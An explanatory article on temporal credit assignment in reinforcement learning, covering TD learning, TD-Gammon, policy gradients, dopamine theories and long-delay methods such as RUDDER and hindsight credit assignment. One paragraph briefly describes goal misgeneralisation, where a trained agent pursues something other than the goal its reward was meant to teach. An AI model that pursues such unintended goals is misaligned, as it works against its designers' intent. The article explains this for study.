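# Temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning: how learning from delayed reward leads to planning, and what it leaves open about goals

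## What temporal credit assignment is and what makes it hard

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later outcome. It is one of the oldest problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Suppose a chess program loses on move 60 because of a bishop exchange on move 20, and every move it made after the exchange was the best available in a lost position. The program receives one number for the whole game. If it makes every move it played less likely in future, it unlearns dozens of good moves along with the bad one. If it instead makes only the last few moves less likely, because they came just before the loss, it doesn't learn to avoid the bishop exchange.

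A human player would look back through the game for the point where it started to go well or badly. A machine needs a procedure for doing this from scores alone, over many thousands of games. The procedures researchers have found rely heavily on predicting how the game will end from the current position, and sometimes also what will happen next.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the problem the wording that researchers still return to. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) noted that a game of chess ends in a win or loss after a vast number of internal decisions, and asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He argued that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only when the decisions are largely independent, and that machines that do this are weak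 problem-solvers. Decisions in chess are far from independent, since whether a knight sacrifice is good or bad depends on the five moves that follow.

Minsky's cautionary example was a system Friedberg had designed to learn to write computer programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran each one, and after a success made the same instructions more likely to appear in the same places. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because a working program depends on groups of instructions acting together, and rewarding instructions one at a time credits the wrong things.

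Minsky's question covers two problems that researchers now distinguish. Temporal credit assignment means finding which moment was responsible for an outcome, such as which of sixty moves lost a game. Structural credit assignment means finding which part of the system was responsible, such as which of a neural network's millions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, produced the bad move. The introductory text *Reinforcement Learning* explains that a single delayed score solves neither problem. In supervised learning, where a program trains on examples with the right answers attached, feedback follows every output, so the temporal problem disappears. Backpropagation then handles the structural problem by calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error. It does the same in most modern reinforcement learning systems, but only after something else has determined which actions to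 encourage.

Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the temporal half. One learning system in the thesis had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and it received a signal only when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. One component chose how to push the cart. Another used the rare failure signal to learn to evaluate the current situation, so that a push could receive credit or blame immediately. This second component belongs to a family of methods now called temporal-difference learning, which assign credit using the difference between successive predictions. Sutton analysed these methods in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988).

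### States, returns and advantages

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, a description of the situation (for chess, the position on the board). It takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a new state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each action in each state. In chess the natural reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, including every move before the last. A single reward like this, given only at the end, is called an outcome reward.

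The agent's task is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Small changes in γ greatly change the weight of distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. Raising γ to 0.999 brings the reward at 1,000 steps back up to 37%. For the chess program, a result forty moves away keeps two thirds of its weight at γ = 0.99 but only about 1.5% at γ = 0.9, so at the lower value a mistake on move 20 would barely change the discounted total.

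One reason to discount future rewards is that if a task never ends, their undiscounted sum can be infinite. Discounting also encourages the agent to finish sooner. Without it, a robot that earns 1 for leaving a maze and nothing otherwise has the same return whether it leaves after ten steps or ten thousand. A third reason is that distant outcomes are noisier. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the variance of an outcome grows with its distance, because chance events and the agent's own random choices accumulate in between. The discount factor therefore reflects both what the designer wants and the limits of what the agent can learn, and the two are easy to confuse.

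From the return come the quantities that do most of the work in credit assignment. The value function v(s) is the return the agent can expect, on average, from state s if it goes on following its present policy. The action value q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

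The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in the same state. In the bishop exchange, without discounting, a position's value is the chance of winning from it. If the program keeps the bishop 80% of the time and wins 65% of those games, and exchanges it 20% of the time and wins 5% of those, the position's value is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.53. Keeping the bishop then has an advantage of +0.12, and exchanging it has an advantage of −0.48. The forty later moves have advantages near zero if they were roughly what the program always plays in such positions. A good analyst would conclude about the same. But the program isn't given these percentages and has to estimate them from the games it has played.

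Policy gradient methods, a large family of training methods, use these numbers directly. They make an action more or less likely according to the return that followed it or, better, according to its advantage. Subtracting v(s) from the return usually reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

It remains unsettled whether the advantage is credit itself or only a convenient proxy for it. Imagine a path that forks at the start, where one branch leads to a reward of 1 whatever the agent does next and the other never leads to it. After the right first turn, every later action has q = 1, so a method that used q as its measure of credit would give credit to all of them. The advantage handles this case correctly, because it is zero for those later actions and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first turn, if the agent picks a branch at random. Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar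 example but still don't choose a single measure. They list nine in common use and define the problem broadly, as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a limited amount of experience. Part of the difficulty is that an action value records a statistical association between an action and what followed it, which is comparatively easy to learn but brittle when the environment changes. A measure of causal influence would hold up better, but inferring causes from associations alone is notoriously hard.

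### Delay, weak influence and too many paths

Credit assignment is much harder in some tasks than in others, whichever measure the agent uses. Pignatelli and colleagues trace this to three properties of the task: the distance between an action and its effect, how much influence actions have, and the number of ways to reach the same result.

The most obvious difficulty is the delay between an action and its reward. An agent may pick up a key in the first minute that opens a door in the tenth. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the delay. With two choices at each step, ten steps allow 1,024 sequences and forty allow about a trillion. Sometimes the early action leads to reward only if the agent does several other things right. The key, for example, is useless unless the agent walks to the door. In other tasks, nothing the agent does after the early action affects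 the result, and it only has to wait. This wait can mislead learning, because most methods use recency as a rough guide to cause and reinforce whatever the agent was doing just before the reward arrived.

Credit assignment is also hard when actions have little influence on the outcome, however soon it comes. An agent trying combinations on a six-digit lock gets no reward from 999,999 of the million possible entries. Researchers often confuse this problem with delay because both produce long stretches without reward, but a lock that opens at once involves no delay. Randomness can have the same effect, because in a noisy enough environment good and bad actions lead to similar distributions of returns, and an agent needs a great many repetitions to tell them apart. The formal measure of an action's influence is how much knowing the action improves a prediction of the return. When this is close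 to zero in nearly every state, there is rarely any signal to pass back.

Credit is harder to assign when many paths lead to the same outcome. Suppose thousands of routes cross an open field to the same gate, so no single step is necessary. The agent can easily stumble on a good route and collect the reward, but after finding a few it stops exploring and never learns accurate values for the rest. Because an advantage compares an action with its alternatives, errors in the alternatives' values make the advantage wrong too. These errors don't affect the agent's score until something blocks the familiar route.

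Finding the reward at all is a separate problem, called exploration. An agent that has never opened the door has nothing to assign credit for. Once it has a successful run in its records, it has to learn from that run that picking up the key mattered and the wandering in between did not. Exploration and credit assignment are hard to tell apart in practice, because failing at either leads to low scores. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest checking the records. If they hold enough successful runs and the agent still fails to improve, the problem is credit assignment. How many runs are enough is an open question, and the answer would help compare methods, since a better method should need a smaller share of successes. Several standard algorithms do poorly with only a handful of successes, and replaying those more often helps considerably.

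### World models and planning

Nothing so far requires the agent to predict what its environment will do. A program can learn that a certain position is worth 0.53 and a certain move −0.48 without being able to work out what the board will look like two moves later. This is called model-free learning. A model-based agent has an explicit component that predicts the next state, and usually the next reward, from the current state and a proposed action. This component is called a world model if the agent learned it from experience, but programmers can also write it in directly, as they can with the rules of chess. Predicting several steps in sequence, each from the one before, produces a rollout, a term also used for a sequence of steps in the real environment.

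The link between credit assignment and planning dates from when the problem was named. Minsky described a unit that learns to evaluate situations as good or bad, and observed that it could evaluate imaginary situations as well as real ones. If the machine also has a second unit that predicts the result of a proposed action, it has some ability to plan.

Earlier work mostly reserved the word "planning" for agents that consult an explicit world model, which rules out planning in a model-free agent by definition, whatever happens inside its network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a definition that leaves open whether such an agent plans. It defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by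 them when it acts. The definition doesn't specify how the agent makes these predictions.

Each requirement excludes something that could be mistaken for planning. A program that picks the move with the highest q predicts a consequence, the return, but never forms a sequence of actions. Replaying a memorised chess opening follows a sequence without evaluating it. The requirement that plans guide action is the hardest to check from outside. A researcher might be able to predict a network's next ten moves perfectly from internal activity that plays no part in producing them, so the researcher has to alter the supposed plan and see whether the behaviour changes.

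Bush and colleagues use "planning" only for what happens at the moment of choice, when the agent compares possible futures before it acts. An agent can also use a model earlier, during learning. It generates imaginary experience, updates its values or policy as though that experience had happened, and later acts without looking ahead. A chess player who calculates at the board is planning at the moment of choice, while one who analyses positions at home and then plays fast games on instinct has planned during learning. Calculating at the board is slower but deals only with the position that has come up, while analysis at home may include positions that never occur. Planning during learning is also a way of assigning credit, since the agent can pass credit back along steps it has only imagined.

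The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the policy, whereas an agent's goal is what its behaviour is directed at across situations, including ones it never met in training. The field's usual vocabulary blurs this distinction. Under its "reward hypothesis", any goal can be treated as maximising expected total reward. Pignatelli and colleagues adopt this hypothesis but distinguish a designer's goal from the agent's own. An agent can earn full reward throughout training and then, in a new situation, competently pursue something other than what the reward was meant to teach. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

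## Backgammon: learning from the difference between successive predictions

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that assigned credit move by move, two years before Minsky asked how a machine should divide the credit for a won game. The program, written for the IBM 704, scored each board position with a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it found there, and worked back on the assumption that each side would pick its best move. This gave the current position a second score, which was usually more reliable than the direct one because it was based on positions later in the game.

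Samuel used the second score to train the weights. After each turn the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the look-ahead score for the present one. Samuel called the difference delta. If the present score was higher, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the program increased the weights of the features that had counted in that position's favour. The program trained against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the program won, the copy took on the program's weights. After 28 games the program was approaching the level of a better-than-average player.

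Samuel ran into two problems that later researchers met again. The first was that the program ignored small deltas, so it tended to credit the position just before a spectacular move instead of the earlier position that had prepared it. He extended the comparison back over more moves until delta was large enough to count, but recognised that credit could then go too far back. The second was that scores can be consistent with one another without measuring how good a position is. A program that counted the squares on the board would give every position the same score, so delta would always be zero. Samuel prevented this by fixing the role of piece advantage by hand. He noted that if the sign of that term had been reversed, the program would have become steadily better at giving its pieces away.

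### The temporal-difference error

In 1988, Sutton extended the idea beyond checkers and tied the predictions to real outcomes. In his example, a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and then corrects the whole week's forecasts. A temporal-difference learner raises the forecast it would make on days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast comes in.

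For an agent that leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γ·v(s′) − v(s)

Here v(s) is the old estimate of the return, and r + γ·v(s′) is a new one, made a step later with one more real reward in hand. The agent moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

v(s) ← v(s) + α·δ

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prediction moves. Researchers call this method bootstrapping because the agent corrects one prediction with another. No reward can follow the end of the task, so the end has a value of zero and the last error compares a prediction with the real reward alone. This ties the predictions to actual outcomes. A learner that gave every state the same score would therefore make errors at the last step.

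Suppose an agent always crosses three states in the order A, B, C. Leaving C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run through the task). Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and start all three values at 0. In the first episode, the error on leaving A or B is 0 because the current and next predictions are both 0. The error on leaving C is 1, so C's value rises to 0.5. In the second episode, B's value moves halfway to 0.5. A's value doesn't change until the third episode. An agent that waits for the final outcome moves all three values halfway to 1 in every episode.

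| Episodes completed | One-step learning (A, B, C) | Waiting for the outcome (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 | 0.875, 0.875, 0.875 |

One-step learning is slower here because the effect of the reward travels back only one state per episode. On a chain of a hundred states, the first state's value wouldn't change until the hundredth episode, which is part of why very long delays need other methods. An agent can also learn faster by simulating extra steps between episodes, as the maze learners discussed later do.

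Bootstrapping has an advantage when outcomes are noisy. Sutton imagines a player who knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. The player reaches a new position, goes from there to the bad one, and then wins by luck. A player learning from the outcome would rate the new position as winning, whereas one using one-step learning would rate it as bad. The bad rating is almost certainly right, because the luck came after the player had reached the bad position.

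Statisticians call this the bias-variance tradeoff. An estimate has high variance if it would change a lot with a different sample of games, and it is biased if it would be wrong even on average over many samples. The final outcome is an unbiased target, but it includes the noise from every step along the way. The next prediction includes only one step of noise, but any error in that prediction becomes part of the target. The chain had no noise and its starting values were badly wrong, so bootstrapping added bias without reducing variance.

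Sutton measured the tradeoff on a random walk over a row of five states. Each walk began in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it stepped off one end, and the learner had to predict the chance of leaving on the right. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learners trained on each set repeatedly until their predictions settled, one-step learning had the smallest error and learning from outcomes the largest.

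This is surprising, since learning from outcomes gives the best fit to the outcomes in the training set, but the best fit to ten walks isn't the best prediction of the next one. Sutton proved that, in a setting like this one, one-step learning converges to the predictions of the Markov process that best explains the observed walks. An agent could calculate the same predictions by estimating every transition probability from the data, but the one-step learner never stores these probabilities. The result depends on a good description of the state. If the bad position always led to a win when reached from the new one, but its description left out how the player got there, one-step learning would misjudge the new position and learning from outcomes would not.

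### Sending the error further back

An agent can also settle for something between one step and the whole game. It keeps a number for each state, called an eligibility trace, which goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Each error then changes the value of every recently visited state in proportion to its trace, e(s):

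v(s) ← v(s) + α·δ·e(s)

In the first episode on the chain, with λ = 0.5, the traces of A, B and C stand at 0.25, 0.5 and 1 when the reward arrives, so their values become 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step learning again. Setting it to 1 moves all three values to 0.5, just as waiting for the outcome did. The reason is that the one-step errors add up to the whole error. If z is the final reward and γ = 1,

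z − v(A) = [v(B) − v(A)] + [v(C) − v(B)] + [z − v(C)]

The agent can therefore make the full correction step by step, without storing the game until it ends. In the random walk, when the learners saw each training set only once, the best λ was about 0.3. One-step learning did a little worse because it was slow to carry information back to earlier states. Both λ and γ set weights that shrink with delay, but γ is part of the return that the agent is trying to predict, while λ affects only how it learns the prediction. Traces also use recency as a rough guide to cause.

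State values are enough for choosing actions only if the agent knows which state each action leads to. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, removes this requirement by learning action values:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The agent compares its old estimate with the value of the best next action, even if it then takes a different one. It can therefore explore at random while learning the values of a policy that doesn't explore. However, taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. A backgammon program doesn't need Q-learning, because the rules already determine what position each move produces.

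### TD-Gammon

Backgammon is a race in which the dice limit each side's moves and a player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the far end of the board. Deep search, which works in chess, is impractical because each turn has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, which makes several hundred continuations. Programmers had instead tried to write down expert judgement or train networks to copy it. Gerald Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) described a network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself.

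The network takes a description of the board as input, passes it through a layer of intermediate ("hidden") units, and produces four estimates. They cover a win for White or Black, each either ordinary or a gammon, which counts double. After every move the training procedure changes the network's weights, w, by

Δw = α·(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ)·Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ·∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the network's estimate at move t, and the sum runs over all positions k from the start of the game up to t. The gradient ∇Yₖ, computed by backpropagation, measures how much each weight affected the estimate for position k. The factor λ reduces the contribution of older positions to the sum. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

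During training, the network chose the moves for both sides by scoring every position it could legally reach and taking the best. Its weights were random at first, and the early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between human players. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit enemy checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. It learned more sophisticated ideas after tens of thousands of games. The best network that received only the number of checkers at each location had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

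But Neurogammon also had hand-made features that encoded expert concepts. When Tesauro gave the same features to the self-taught networks, they played better than Neurogammon and every other program. These networks became TD-Gammon 1.0 and its successors, which he tested against some of the best players in the world.

| Version | Look-ahead | Opponents | Games | Net result | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
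| 1.0 (1991) | Own move only | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | 51 | −13 points | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 2-ply | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 points | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 2-ply | Robertie | 40 | −1 point | −0.03 |

These are small samples for a dice game in which a gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points, so the improvement from −13 to −7 proves little by itself. The judgement of Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played versions 1.0 and 2.1, is stronger evidence. He estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class players, whereas the best earlier commercial program lost 0.66. He put version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans. According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, the world champion beat the program by only 8 points over 100 games in 1998.

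The hand-made features mattered, since TD-Gammon matched Neurogammon without them and surpassed it with them. But Neurogammon had them too, so they can't explain why TD-Gammon 1.0 was so much stronger. The comparison between these two programs is the best evidence for the training method, because Neurogammon had copied experts while TD-Gammon had learned from the results of its own play.

It is harder to tell how much search contributed, because version 2.0 had also trained for much longer. In a 2-ply search, the program considers its own move and then the opponent's possible rolls and replies. This is planning in the sense of Bush and colleagues, with the rules of the game, supplied by the programmers, as the model. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked players, thought TD-Gammon's positional judgement was far better than his own but found that humans could still beat it in technical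 positions by calculating. Tesauro expected a deeper, 3-ply search to remove many of its endgame errors.

TD-Gammon played this well even though its estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, which is much larger than the differences that often separate good moves. The positions it compared on each turn differed by only one move, so the network made nearly the same error on all of them and still ranked them correctly. An agent's advantage estimates can therefore be accurate even when its value estimates are not.

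The program also changed how people play. For thirty years experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead, and within a few years slotting had almost vanished from tournaments. The analysis relied on rollouts, in which the program plays out the game thousands of times after each option. This test is partly circular because it evaluates moves using the program's own play, but players who adopted the new opening also won tournaments with it.

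It's less clear how far this success should carry over to other tasks. Tesauro pointed out how much backgammon helps the learner. The dice make it explore varied positions and ensure that even random play eventually reaches a result. In games without dice, self-play can settle into a narrow set of positions where a terrible strategy looks good against itself. Simple ideas, such as avoiding exposed checkers, also work well enough in backgammon that the network played better than a beginner early in training. Tesauro doubted that chess or Go would help the learner as much.

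### Learning the policy directly

TD-Gammon has no separate policy, since it scores positions and takes the best. The other main approach adjusts the policy itself. In the simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the agent plays out an episode and then changes the policy's parameters, θ, for each action it took:

Δθ = α·G·∇log π(a|s)

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the gradient is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A high return G produces a large step in that direction, and a negative return a step the other way.

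The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. The agent can thus estimate how to improve from sampled episodes, without knowing how its environment works.

These estimates are very noisy because, without discounting, REINFORCE gives every move in a won chess game the same credit, including blunders. REINFORCE still works in the long run because blunders are more common in lost games than in won ones, but the agent may need an enormous number of games before the difference shows.

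Subtracting a baseline from the return removes much of the noise. Suppose an agent has two actions, with returns of 10 and 11. Using the raw returns, it strengthens whichever action it happens to try, and a few early tries of the worse action can make that action a habit. With a baseline of 10.5, the updates have weights of −0.5 and +0.5, and the agent learns the right thing from either action. Any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1:

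Σ π(a|s)·∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The usual baseline is the value function, which the agent learns together with the policy in actor-critic training. The critic learns values by temporal-difference learning, and the actor, which is the policy, uses them to adjust its choices without waiting for the end of the episode, as in the pole-balancing system of Sutton's thesis. If the critic's values are exact, the temporal-difference error δ after action a in state s averages to the advantage, q(s, a) − v(s), so a single error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage, though errors in the critic's values make it biased.

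Generalised advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the idea of λ to this problem. It adds up the current error and all later ones, with less weight on the later ones:

Â = δ₀ + γλ·δ₁ + (γλ)²·δ₂ + …

Suppose the chain A, B, C is one route among several, and the critic has the values it learned after three episodes: 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875. The temporal-difference errors along the route are then 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125. For the action taken in A, the estimated advantage is 0.375 at λ = 0, about 0.59 at λ = 0.5 and 0.875 at λ = 1. At λ = 1, the estimate is the full return minus v(A), so the critic serves only as a baseline and can't bias the policy's average update. Lower settings reduce the noise from the rest of the episode, but the critic's errors can then bias the update.

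### Dopamine

Temporal-difference learning also became the leading theory of what dopamine does in learning. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that most of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques behaved like δ. The neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, didn't react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The main recent challenge is a model called ANCCR, in which the brain looks back from a reward to find which cues preceded it. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) supported ANCCR in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They found that mice needed about 94 pairings of a tone with sugar water when the pairings came a minute apart, but only about 9 when they came ten minutes apart, so the total learning time was about the same. ANCCR predicts this and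 the temporal-difference models they tested did not, although the pattern did not hold at intervals of an hour. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found that the dopamine response to a cue weakened when extra rewards came without warning but not when another cue preceded them. They concluded that this conflicts with ANCCR and fits temporal-difference learning, if the model represents the time between trials suitably. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes their conclusion because mice may treat two cues for the same reward as alike. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* points out that looking back may not be the real difference between the theories, since temporal-difference learning also uses each error to correct earlier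 states. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, regard the original finding as one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also cite evidence that dopamine supports learning when there is no reward at all. They expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or to abandon it.

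## The key-and-door task: reward that comes long after the decisive action

In backgammon, the next few positions usually show whether a move helped. In other tasks, the decisive action has no visible effect for a long time. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues built a task around this problem in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (2019). The agent starts in a room with a key, and picking up the key earns nothing. It then spends a long time in a second room collecting apples, which earn rewards. The third room has a door, which the agent can open for one more reward only if it has the key.

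Standard reinforcement learning struggles with this task whether or not it discounts the door's reward. The apple phase in these experiments typically lasts 30 seconds, or 450 steps at 15 frames a second. With a discount factor γ of 0.96, which Hung and colleagues used for some agents, a reward 450 steps away keeps about a hundred-millionth of its weight. At 0.99 it keeps about 1%, and at 0.998 about 41%. γ therefore has to be very close to 1, but then the return that follows the key also includes the rewards from all the apples.

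Hung and colleagues measured the damage with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average policy update divided by the variance of the updates. With γ = 1 it is roughly

SNR ≈ |average update|² / (C · variance of apple rewards + variance without the apple phase)

where C doesn't depend on the rewards. When the apple term dominates, doubling the variance of the apple rewards halves the ratio, and the agent needs twice as many episodes to make up for it. In one of their tasks this variance was 630, a standard deviation of about 25 points. Suppose having the key adds 10 points to the return. The agent would then need about 50 episodes with the key and 50 without it before the difference in average return reached twice its standard error. That is for a single decision, and the same noise enters the update for everything else the agent did in the first room.

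### Memory is not enough

Hung and colleagues tested how far a better memory helps, using a task in which the agent sees a coloured square, collects apples for 30 seconds, and then has to pick the matching square out of four. An agent with an external memory, which stores a record of every step, learned to do this even at γ = 0.96, because the choice comes just before its reward. An agent without one did no better than chance.

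In a second version, the agent had to find the square first. When the apples were worth five points each, the agent with the external memory never learned that looking for the square led to more reward. It wandered at random in the first phase and could use its memory later only if it had happened to see the square.

The key task tests long-term credit assignment without requiring memory. An agent facing the door doesn't need to remember anything, since walking to the door is always the right move. When the apple rewards varied little, even agents without an external memory learned to fetch the key.

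Tianwei Ni and colleagues drew the same distinction for transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023). They designed simple tasks that separately varied how far back an agent had to remember and how long after an action its reward came. Transformers helped agents use observations from as many as 1,500 steps earlier, but they didn't improve long-term credit assignment.

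Some record of the past is still necessary. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpikeCredit* that information about individual steps can't be recovered from the final outcome if neither the policy nor its history kept it. They used the internal activity of spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, to divide a final reward among the steps before it. On four simulated movement tasks, returns were 723% to 1,781% higher than for spiking networks that learned from the final reward alone. They also used cues such as how far the body had moved and how much effort it had exerted to judge which steps mattered. These cues suit walking and swimming, where progress is visible at every step, but would probably help less in the key-and-door task.

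### Carrying value back through memory

Hung and colleagues' own solution, temporal value transport, uses the agent's memory to decide where credit should go. Their agent retrieves stored records by content. When it stands at the door it has to predict its return, which depends on whether it has the key, so it learns to retrieve records from the room where the key was. If a retrieval is strong enough, the algorithm adds part of the value predicted at the door to the reward at the earlier step:

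r(earlier step) ← r(earlier step) + α·w·v(door)

Here w is the retrieval weight on that step's record, and α is a discount for the jump. The algorithm skips recent steps because ordinary learning can handle them. The agent can still discount ordinary rewards such as the apples, because the door's value reaches the first room by the jump. With this discounting, the return used for training in the first room had almost a hundred times less variance than the full undiscounted return.

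When the apple rewards were noisy, only the agent with value transport learned to pick up the key reliably. It was also the only one to solve a longer task with two apple phases, in which the key opened a door that hid a coloured square, and the agent had to match the square at the end.

However, the credit goes to whatever the agent retrieves, which may not be what caused the reward. On a standard task that needed no long-term credit assignment, stray retrievals made the agent slightly worse than the same agent without transport. The mechanism also never triggered in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the agent has to complete a long sequence of actions by chance before it receives any reward.

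### Moving the reward to the decisive step

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) changes where the reward appears. It trains a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, to predict the whole episode's return at every step. Each change in the prediction becomes the reward for the step that caused it.

Suppose there are no apples and the agent takes the key half the time. The door opens with probability 0.9 if the agent has the key and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it opens. The predicted return starts at 0.5. If the agent takes the key, the prediction rises to 0.9, so that step receives a reward of +0.4. If it leaves the key, the prediction falls to 0.1 and the step receives −0.4. When an agent with the key reaches the door, it gets +0.1 if the door opens and −0.9 if it doesn't, which averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 =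 0. The agent can therefore learn the value of taking the key from the immediate reward alone. With apples, the prediction also changes in the second room, but those changes become rewards for the steps in which the agent collects apples.

Counting the initial 0.5, the rewards in a successful episode add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, the same as before. Because each episode's total is unchanged, the best policy is also unchanged, as with some forms of reward shaping. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that value transport, which adds reward, does not guarantee this.

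These differences resemble temporal-difference errors, but the network learns its predictions directly from complete episodes and their returns, so information about the door doesn't have to travel back one state at a time. Later states can still hide the importance of earlier actions. If a picture of the room near the door shows the agent holding the key, the network can predict the return from that picture and ignore the moment when the agent picked up the key. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the network the changes between consecutive steps.

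RUDDER learned faster than both temporal-difference learning and learning from full returns on a task like the key task, in which the first action selects one of two branches and random events then add to a final reward. Its lead grew with the delay. In tests on 52 Atari video games, RUDDER learned faster than PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, on 32 of them, but finished with higher scores on only 29, just over half. The gains were largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. RUDDER has trouble with very long sequences, and an error in its predictions can create a reward for an irrelevant step.

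*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two later, simpler methods. One divides the return equally among all the steps, which is the division Minsky warned about. The other fits the return using random subsets of the steps.

### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

An agent can also start from an outcome and estimate which actions probably led to it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, showed how to calculate advantages this way. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and h(a|s, y) the probability that it took a, given that outcome y followed. By Bayes' rule,

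P(y|s, a) = P(y|s)·h(a|s, y) / π(a|s)

If the only reward is an undiscounted r(y) that depends on the outcome, the action value and the state value are

q(s, a) = Σ P(y|s, a)·r(y) = Σ P(y|s)·[h(a|s, y) / π(a|s)]·r(y)

v(s) = Σ P(y|s)·r(y)

Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Σ P(y|s)·[h(a|s, y) / π(a|s) − 1]·r(y)

With the same probabilities as before, the door opens in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of episodes. The agent had the key in 0.45/0.5 = 90% of those, so the ratio for taking the key is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the advantage is 0.5 × (1.8 − 1) × 1 = +0.4. For leaving the key, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the advantage is 0.5 × (0.2 − 1) × 1 = −0.4. Suppose the agent also turns left on entering the room 30% of the time, and this affects nothing. Then it also turned left in 30% of the episodes in which the door opened, so the ratio is 1 and the advantage is 0.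 Rewards from apples likewise add nothing to the advantage of taking the key if having it makes no difference to them.

The formula also works when the agent gets lucky. In 5% of episodes, the agent leaves the key and the door opens anyway. REINFORCE would make leaving the key more likely after such an episode. The hindsight estimate from the same episode is +0.8 for taking the key and −0.8 for leaving it, because the door usually opens for agents that have the key. The agent can therefore learn from each episode about actions it didn't take.

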